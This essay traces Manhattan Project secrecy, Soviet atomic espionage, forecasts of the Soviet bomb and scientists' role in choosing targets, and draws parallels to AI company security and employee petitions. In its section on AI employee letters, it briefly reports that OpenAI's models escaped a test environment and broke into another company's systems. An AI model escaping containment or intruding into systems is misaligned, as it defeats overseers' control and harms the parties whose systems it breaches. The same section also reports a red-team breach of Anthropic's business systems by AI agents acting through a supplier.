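| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs | A reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall | A description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium |
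| From late 1944 | Fuchs | Plutonium from a reactor splits spontaneously |
| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean | America and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass | The explosive lenses and the initiator |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb |

Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the British programme in 1941 and became a Soviet source while in Britain. Hall was an American physicist at Los Alamos, and Greenglass was a machinist there who worked on the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inward. George Koval, an American whom the Soviets had recruited before the war, became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, passed on documents from Canada.

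Ord dates Hall's description of the implosion bomb to October 1944, but he says the Soviets first learned that implosion might be useful in March 1945, from an unknown source. Perhaps Hall's report was slow to reach anyone who could use it.

Compartmentalisation did little to stop these leaks because the spies mostly passed on what their own jobs required them to know. Greenglass, for example, gave away information about the lenses he worked on. Los Alamos's partial exemption from compartmentalisation may have helped Hall and Fuchs, but to stop them, stricter rules would have had to exclude them from the problem they had been hired to solve.

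The Soviet intelligence service also obtained American secrets through Britain. It had a list of Americans it wanted to recruit, but for several years it recruited none of them, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its best information about the American project came from Britain instead, because the two governments were exchanging results, and security in New Mexico could not protect information that was also held in London.

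The spies were helping a wartime ally of the United States. The United States was sending the Soviet Union great quantities of equipment and industrial information, and even shipped it a kilogram of deliberately impure uranium metal. Recruiters rarely offered physicists money and had more success with appeals to the good of the world. Ord quotes a Soviet estimate that the spies had supplied about 10,000 typed pages by the end.

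Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945 (they gave the date as the 10th and the yield as five kilotons), but Holloway has seen no document showing that they knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. He believes Hiroshima surprised Stalin.

### The copied bomb and the time it saved

The Soviet Union was slow to act on what its spies obtained. When the MAUD report reached Moscow, German armies were advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from his British spies seemed too good. Stalin approved a small project only in September 1942. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, read the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was far more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

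Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. Some believed that another Soviet team was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. He and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, decided to follow the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to be quick. *Restricted Data*'s "Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project" (2012) reproduces two of the diagrams they had, one showing the dimensions of the Nagasaki bomb's body and the other its electrical systems. Holloway calls the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 a copy, though probably not an exact one, since an exact copy would have been more expensive to make.

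In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the success of the Soviet bomb project. The scientists were furious and published the secret record. They admitted that the intelligence had saved them from false trails, but showed that it had left them many questions to solve, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. Both sides had reputations to protect, but the record does support the scientists' claim that they were capable of the physics, since Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had already calculated a critical mass of ten kilograms for uranium-235 in 1941.

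Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet programme are fairly close together. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range. History Today reports an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's contribution alone. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of his book, Holloway thought stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the programme. Richard Rhodes estimates that they saved two years, mainly because the Soviets heard about the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945.

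Rhodes's figure is probably at the high end. It treats two years of early knowledge as two years of progress, but Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. The work was still at the laboratory stage. Knowing about plutonium helped Soviet scientists choose the right experiments, but they could not build the reactors in those two years.

Having a bomb design also speeds up a program only if the design work would otherwise have been finished last. For the Soviet Union, uranium was the bigger problem. In August 1945 its government did not know where the project's uranium would come from. In Germany that year, Khariton and a colleague had found about a hundred tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov said saved the project a year on its first experimental reactor. This one lucky find therefore saved about as much time as all the spying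 did by the lower estimates, though the two savings may have overlapped.

Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947. The project had to shut its first plutonium reactor for a year, and it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, though the stolen reports covered both reactors and enrichment. Holloway says that if the enriched uranium had come sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simple gun type, which did not need the secrets of implosion.

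### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

By September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who oversaw the project from Washington, worried that Roosevelt expected to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American monopoly after the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they told Stimson that the secret could not last long in a free country. In a memorandum of 30 September, they estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years and proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* reports that neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

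Stimson did pass on the warning to Truman, the new president. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), dated 25 April, he wrote that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that it was "practically certain" the United States would not keep it indefinitely. Many scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process.

Other people made very different forecasts. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports most of those below, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) reports the CIA's.

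| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | 20 years | 1965 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| 1946 | Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 5 years | 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
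| 1948 | Arthur Compton | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most likely | 1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA's last forecast. An American weather plane picked up signs of the test on 3 September, and Truman announced it on the 23rd. The National Security Archive notes that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, denied that the agency had been surprised, saying its forecast was off by only a "few months". That was true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but the date it had considered most likely was almost four years too late.

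Bush and Conant came closest. Their estimate of three or four years is almost exact if counted from Hiroshima, and a little early if counted from the memorandum. Gordin thinks such vagueness explains a good deal, since forecasters rarely said whether they meant a first reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people went on saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949. The forecasts also suited the forecasters' own views. Bush and Conant wanted international exchange, which a short American lead made urgent, while Groves thought the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage.

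Groves knew more about the project than anyone, yet his forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb were among the worst. He had secretly bought almost all of the world's known uranium, 97 per cent by Gordin's figure, so he expected the Soviet Union to run short. Most of the scientists who estimated a shorter time did not know about the purchases. Groves was right that uranium supply and industrial capacity would slow the Soviets down, but uranium was more common than he realised. Wellerstein adds that the Soviet Union could use forced labour to mine ores too poor to be worth mining in the United States. Gordin notes that Groves also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying, yet seems to have left it out of his estimates.

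The CIA made the same mistake about uranium despite better evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use on such a scale except to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The CIA's analysts saw that this might mean two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets could not be running a project that size, because prewar geological surveys showed too little uranium. In fact the Soviets had been mining new deposits in the Urals since 1946.

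Steury observes that the CIA's forecasts became more precise and less accurate over time. The analysts dismissed a spy's report because they considered it soft evidence and the lack of uranium a hard fact.

The American lead lasted a little over four years from the Trinity test. Secrecy about the design could have done little to lengthen it, since the Soviets had the design by October 1945. Buying up uranium did more, as did the wartime destruction of the Soviet economy.

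### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a technical account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It described how the Americans had separated isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium. Groves commissioned it to protect the remaining secrets. Thousands of scientists were about to go home, and he could not expect them all to say nothing. The scientists could discuss what was in the report, but anything it left out, above all implosion, remained secret, and anyone who revealed it could face prosecution.

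According to Wellerstein's Restricted Data, secrecy shaped even the Smyth Report's title. The words "Atomic Bombs" were supposed to be stamped in red on the cover, but almost nobody did this in the rush before publication, so the subtitle became the title.

The report would have been a great help to most countries, but Ord thinks it mainly helped the Soviets by confirming what their spies had told them, with one exception. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor can shut down. The editors removed that sentence from the second version. Soviet readers later compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the omission showed them that the problem mattered. The same kind of mistake had alerted Flerov to the American project.

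In any case, the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb was possible, and no security rule could have hidden the explosion. Ord describes the decision to build a bomb as a bet in which a government loses everything it has spent if it stops too soon or if the weapon turns out to be impossible. Hiroshima removed the second risk, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as it knew the bomb worked.

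### Whom the secrecy kept out at home

Later secret programmes followed the project's model of hiding budgets and telling Congress as little as possible. Congress voted the money without knowing its purpose, so no elected body considered whether the United States should build the bomb, or what to do with it after Germany was beaten.

Truman was vice-president until Roosevelt died in April 1945. According to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, he understood the full scope of the project only when Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April, about three months before the first bomb was ready. Stalin had signed an order for atomic research two and a half years before that briefing. Truman also did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue their atomic partnership after the war, because Roosevelt had not shown the agreement to his advisers.

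Compartmentalisation kept scientists from discussing the consequences of their work with colleagues at other sites. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in the study that Hatz reviews, argue that this kind of secrecy can severely damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. In 1945, for example, the officials who most needed an estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb got it from Groves, and few people knew enough to tell him he was wrong.

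### Ideas, weights and AI company security

Ord uses the Soviet successes to argue against building the most powerful AI first and then using the lead over rivals to make it safe. He says that even with security as good as Los Alamos's, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, leaving almost no lead. He concludes that researchers have to work on safety while they make AI more capable.

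The dates fit Ord's range. The MAUD summary took about two months to leak, the plutonium route about two years, and the details of the finished implosion bomb about three months. Ord acknowledges that the Soviets were unusual in having an established spy network and many sympathisers in the West, and that no other country did nearly as well. He suspects that a commitment to open technology could similarly motivate leakers today.

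He does not discuss a weakness in his argument. The ideas reached the Soviets within months, but the bomb took them four years. Rivals were "only just behind" in knowledge but far behind in uranium, reactors and plutonium. A rival that stole an AI training method would similarly still need enormous numbers of chips to use it. A leaked method therefore need not end an AI company's lead if that lead depends on its data centres.

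Stolen weights would be different, because running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training it did. It is as if Fuchs could have smuggled a working bomb to Moscow and duplicated it there. But while Fuchs's documents taught the Soviets how to make their own bombs, stolen weights would not teach the thief how to train the next model. The advantage would last only until the owner's next release, unless the thief stole that model too.

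Two incidents reported in October 2026 suggest that AI companies are vulnerable to both outsiders and insiders. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed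 weights.

Neither incident shows that anyone could steal a leading model, and Anthropic's account is consistent with the company guarding its weights better than its offices. But the agents gained access through a supplier, much as the Soviets gained access through Britain, and salary records and private messages could help a spy service decide whom to approach. The alleged recording would have captured conversations, which are harder to protect than a file because executives and researchers have to talk to each other.

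Model weights may be easier to protect than the secrets of Los Alamos. Hall and Fuchs needed to understand implosion to do their jobs, so they could take that knowledge with them. Most AI researchers need to use a model, but few need a copy of its weights. A company could keep the weights on a few machines and limit how fast data can leave them, without stopping its staff from working together. Selling access to the model makes this harder, because a company with millions of customers has to run copies in many data centres, some of which belong to other firms.

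Aschenbrenner's secure site would do less to protect ideas. Los Alamos was such a site, and Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all spied while working there. Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, but a ban on German refugees would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists. AI companies also depend on researchers from many countries, and a government that sent foreign researchers away might lose more than it gained in security.

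Groves's hold on uranium slowed the Soviets, which offers some support for restricting a rival's supply of advanced chips. But if the American government judged China's progress by how many chips China had been able to buy, it could repeat the CIA's mistake of 1947 and explain away a capable Chinese model because China seemed to have too few chips to train it.

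## How much scientists influenced the use of the bomb

Because of Groves's secrecy, few people outside the project could discuss what to do with the bomb, so officials depended on the project's scientists for expert opinion. Writers who compare those scientists with AI developers disagree about how much influence the scientists had. Michael Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that they "felt impotent" and lacked the authority to limit the new technology's use. According to Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), the lesson for AI is that scientists have "considerable influence and agency".

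In 1945 a few scientists advised the officials who planned the bomb's use, and most of these advisers supported dropping it on Japan. The scientists who objected worked mainly at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and they mostly had to raise their objections through the advisers or Groves.

### How the bomb came to be designed for cities

The first targets considered for the bomb were ships and harbours. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls warned that a bomb would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use, and suggested exploding one underwater near a naval base. In 1943 the committee that oversaw the American project favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk. *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (Malloy, 2007) finds that the change from fleets to cities began at Los Alamos. Officials in Washington hardly discussed targets again until the spring of 1945, so the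 bomb's designers narrowed the choice for them.

By November 1943 William Parsons's division was designing five kinds of bomb, some meant to explode underwater, and considering whether one would fit inside a torpedo. Oppenheimer, Bethe and von Neumann calculated that the blast from a bomb exploding in the air would do almost no damage to ships. An underwater explosion might damage ships up to two miles away in deep water, but perhaps only 300 yards away in a shallow harbour. In December Oppenheimer, who thought Parsons was pursuing too many designs, proposed postponing the underwater bomb. Parsons objected but soon gave way, and apparently neither man consulted senior officials in Washington.

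An aircraft would drop the bomb from about 30,000 feet, to have time to escape, and the bomb would explode well above the ground. Its blast would flatten light buildings over a wide area but do little to bunkers or warships. Crews could easily find a city from that height, and a bomb that missed its aiming point would still do great damage there. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the bomb would explode at the height that would wreck the most "dwellings and factories".

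Historians often explain the choice of cities as targets by the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed as many as 100,000 people and made an atomic attack on a city seem a small step. Malloy points out that the bomb's design came before American air forces turned to deliberately bombing whole urban areas in late 1944 and early 1945. His account is the best evidence that scientists influenced how the bomb was used, though unintentionally. Oppenheimer and Parsons, a naval officer, wanted a working bomb quickly, and one that exploded in the air was the easiest to make. A different design might not have saved the cities, since little of the Japanese fleet was left to attack by the summer of 1945.

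Some people at Los Alamos wanted to spare cities. In May 1944 the physicist Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies, asked whether the best first use might be a demonstration in nearly uninhabited country. That September Parsons complained to Groves about "tender souls" and about proposals to invite foreign observers to a test in an American desert. He predicted that the observers would be disappointed, because the explosion would not be "one thousand feet over Times Square". Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that he agreed completely with Parsons. Bush and Conant included a demonstration in their September 1944 proposal for international control but failed to interest Stimson in it.

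### The Target Committee, April and May 1945

In April 1945 the Army Air Forces and the project formed a Target Committee, whose scientists included Ramsey, von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney. At their first meeting, on 27 April, the members decided to look for large urban areas at least three miles across. They met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office. *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) records that the candidates also had to be vulnerable to blast and likely to escape other bombing until August. Kyoto, with a million people, headed the list. The members thought its inhabitants unusually intelligent and therefore "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". The committee also wanted the crew to aim by sight, and to wait for good weather if necessary.

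On 28 May the committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata as targets. Most of the war factories in these cities were on the outskirts, where the blast would hit fewer buildings, so the committee agreed to ignore the factories and aim the first bomb at the centre of the city.

The strongest objections came from two officials who were not scientists, Stimson and General Marshall. On 16 May Stimson told Truman that the use of new weapons should spare civilians as far as possible. On 29 May Marshall suggested bombing a large naval base first and, if that was not enough, warning people to leave certain manufacturing areas before those areas were destroyed. The next day Stimson summoned Groves, and he and Marshall rejected the target list, objecting most to Kyoto. Hiroshima and Niigata were soon candidates again, but Stimson kept Kyoto off the list despite further requests from Groves.

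### The Interim Committee, 31 May and 1 June

Stimson chaired the Interim Committee. The Nuclear Museum lists eight members, three of whom ran scientific institutions or wartime research: Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee's Scientific Panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. Nobody had asked the committee to choose targets, but on 31 May, with the panel and Groves present, the discussion turned to how to use the bomb.

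Over lunch they considered a demonstration, which Atomic Archive credits Lawrence with suggesting. The objections it lists were that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Lawrence remembered Oppenheimer and Groves saying that only an attack on real buildings would demonstrate anything.

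That afternoon, after Marshall had left, Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should impress as many of the inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. Malloy describes this as an apparent compromise between the military target that Stimson wanted and the Target Committee's plan to destroy a city. Conant's wording was probably the most direct contribution any scientist made to the choice of target, but its main effect was to let Stimson think of a city as a military target. Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided to ignore factories, and Malloy finds no evidence that Groves told either man. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge in the city centre, and the explosion left the main war plants on the outskirts largely untouched.

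The committee met again on 1 June. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023), the notes of that meeting describe the final choice of target as "essentially a military decision" and recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June. He said he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and that he feared conventional bombing would leave no suitable place to show the new weapon's strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

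### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

Seven scientists in Chicago wrote a report, dated 11 June 1945, for a committee that Stimson had appointed. James Franck, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany, chaired the group, which included Szilard and Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued for a demonstration of the bomb, mainly because of what the group expected to happen after the war.

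The Franck Report, written in June 1945, predicted that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, even if the United States kept its research secret. The Soviet Union took four. The report reasoned that a country that large almost certainly had uranium. It also argued that having more bombs than an enemy would not make the United States safe, because the enemy could hide bombs in American cities and explode them all at once. Without an international agreement, the country would have to scatter its people and industry so widely that no attack was worth making. An agreement required trust, and other countries would hardly trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning.

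Franck's group therefore wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. The group also argued that if an agreement was impossible and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the race by leaving the bomb unused and letting other countries guess whether it worked.

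This second argument also counts against a demonstration, which would have shown the Soviet Union that the bomb worked. Another weakness of the proposal is that Franck's group doubted the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight even if dropped on a city, but did not explain why a demonstration would do better.

Project officials inked out a sentence of the report and softened a line saying that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

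The Interim Committee had asked its panel for advice on the first use of the bomb, and the panel replied on 16 June. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed, but said they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used, which might have eased one of the Chicago group's worries.

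The panel's reply barely addresses the argument of Franck's group, which had asked what would help to prevent an arms race, because the panel was thinking mainly about ending the war. The panel also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems, though it had just confidently answered one such problem, whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. According to Malloy, the reply, which Oppenheimer wrote, also hid how badly the panel was divided, and Lawrence apparently went on arguing for a demonstration.

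The Interim Committee accepted the panel's view on 21 June, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office. A different reply might have mattered. Stimson and Marshall were already uneasy about destroying cities, and four of the project's most senior physicists could have given them a reason to press their concerns. But Groves wanted the bomb used, as did James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the committee.

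### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard next tried to reach the president directly. In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out using them in the present phase of the war (quoted in Mitchell, *The First Nuclear Protest*). The next day he urged colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos to take a moral stand, reminding them that people condemned Germans who had not protested against the Nazis (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

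On the same day, 4 July, Britain formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) that Bush and Chadwick attended. Groves was meanwhile looking for ways to act against Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford.

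The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 co-signers in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They conceded that the United States might then be forced to use it, and asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Of the seven members of Franck's group, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed.

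Szilard gave the petition to Arthur Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, an assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Officials later drew up lists of the signers, rating each one "Important" or "Not Important" and often giving the date that person left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

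Compton also suggested a poll, which Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, organised in mid-July. Section chiefs showed five options to some of their staff, who voted in secret. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding two divisions.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
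| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

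The most popular answer is ambiguous because Daniels did not define a "military demonstration". It could mean exploding a bomb where it would kill few people, or dropping one on a Japanese army base or even a city and then pausing. Under the first reading, 85 per cent of voters wanted a demonstration or no use at all. Under the second, 61 per cent accepted an attack on Japan without a prior demonstration. An official could have cited the poll to support either position, though only 15 per cent chose the option closest to what the military did.

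### Why historians find no single decision

By the time the Chicago scientists voted, the plans they hoped to change were nearly complete. On 25 July General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August. He also ordered it to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Malloy's *Four Days in May* calls the order the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb, but Stimson and Marshall approved it, and no document shows Truman giving the order himself.

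J. Samuel Walker, for many years the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the scholarship in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (1990). He found broad agreement that officials had always assumed they would use the bomb once it was ready and saw no reason not to. He credits the historian Martin Sherwin with showing that senior officials never seriously questioned this assumption from the start of the project. A later study by the political scientist Leon Sigal concluded that Groves and other officers made most of the important choices about targets and timing, which left Truman little real power except to stop them.

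The familiar account that Truman chose the bomb over an invasion comes largely from a 1947 article by Stimson. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* that the United States was still preparing for a November 1945 invasion and planned to drop as many bombs as it took. There is no wartime evidence that anyone gave Truman one casualty estimate with the bomb and another without it.

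Franck and Szilard had little influence partly because they wanted Truman and his advisers to decide whether to use the bomb, and those officials did not regard that as an open question. Scientists such as Conant, who advised on how to use it, had more influence.

### The dispute over motives

Historians have long argued about why officials wanted to use the bomb. Stimson said the aim was to end the war without a bloody invasion. In 1965 Gar Alperovitz argued that Japan was close to surrender, that Truman's advisers knew it, and that they used the bomb mainly to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. Other historians attacked his evidence, and one called his book "creative writing".

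In 1975, Barton Bernstein took a middle position. He considered five alternatives to the bomb: a demonstration, softer surrender terms, following up Japanese peace feelers, waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war, and relying on conventional weapons. Each looked riskier or less promising to officials than the bomb. He concluded that they used it to end the war and save American lives, and that diplomatic gains were "a bonus".

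New sources have supported parts of both accounts. In his Potsdam conference diary, published in 1980, Truman wrote "Fini Japs" about the moment when the Soviet Union would join the war, which suggests he thought the bomb unnecessary. The next day he wrote to his wife that Soviet entry would end the war a year sooner, as if he expected a long war. Truman later claimed an invasion could have killed half a million Americans, but the highest estimate Bernstein found in wartime records was 46,000.

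Walker concluded in 1990 that ending the war was the main motive for using the bomb and diplomacy a secondary one, which is close to Bernstein's view. He also reported a consensus that the war would have ended fairly soon without the bomb or an invasion. *What Recent Scholarship Concludes About Hiroshima* (2005), History News Network's summary of his review from that year, says that Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender before Hiroshima. Wellerstein thinks nobody can separate the effect of the bombs on Japan's cabinet from that of the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, which began on the day of the Nagasaki bombing.

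The scientists were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Franck's group wanted to keep its trust, and the panel thought using the bomb could improve international relations. Truman could have found scientists who agreed with him whichever motive mattered more to him, so the dispute over his motives does little to settle how much influence the scientists had.

### What Truman understood

Wellerstein wrote in 2013 that what Truman thought about the bomb was the wrong question to ask, but he has since written a book about it, *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). According to his summary of the book, Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and the one major decision he did make was about something else, which he did not fully understand.

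That decision was to spare Kyoto. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children, and that the target would be purely military. Historians had often treated this as self-deception, but in the American Institute of Physics interview *Q&A* (2026), Wellerstein said he had come to think Truman meant it. Stimson had been arguing for removing Kyoto from the list because it was a cultural capital. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises the rest of Wellerstein's argument, that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima and left Truman believing that Hiroshima was a military site. When Truman told the public on 9 August that Hiroshima was "a military base", he was probably repeating this mistake.

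On this account, the destruction of Nagasaki that same day also surprised Truman. Groves reported on 10 August that another bomb could be ready as early as the 17th. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to use the bomb "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

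Wellerstein's reading explains the diary, the public statement and the order to stop without assuming that Truman lied. But it depends partly on the lack of any known evidence from the time that Truman saw the order to drop the bombs, and he may have seen it. Japan's first offer to surrender also reached Washington on 10 August, which could have been reason enough to stop. Malloy, writing earlier, thought Truman half knew what Hiroshima was and welcomed target reports that emphasized its factories and military installations.

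If Wellerstein is right that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base, he might have learned otherwise from the petition. Szilard's first version described the bomb as a means of annihilating cities. The final version mentions cities only when it warns of future wars, so even if Truman had read it, he could still have believed that Hiroshima was a base.

### Letters from AI company employees

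Employees of AI companies can protest in public, and in 2026 they did so twice in large numbers. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, staff at Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own companies' leaders to refuse as well. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI within the first days, some anonymous. Google's parent company has nearly 200,000 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed.

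Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building frontier AI. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers warned that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing such work.

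The petition did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a policy analyst as saying that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause.

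Some slowing followed, though not through the government. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Neither the delay nor the agreement is the international effort that the signers requested.

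AI companies can also punish employees whose communications they object to. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was his job. The three fear that the firings have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

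The public cannot tell from these accounts which side is right. Groves's search for evidence against Szilard shows that an employer can use a secrecy rule against a critic, but people with sincere concerns can also break a reasonable rule.

### Public speech, scarce skills and executives who sign

AI employees can speak far more freely than the Chicago scientists could. The Franck Report carried a warning about the Espionage Act, and Szilard had to go through Groves's chain of command to reach the president, while Google and OpenAI staff could make their case on a public website. Voters and legislators can take up a public argument that a company's managers have rejected. In 1945 the American public did not know that scientists were arguing about the use of the bomb.

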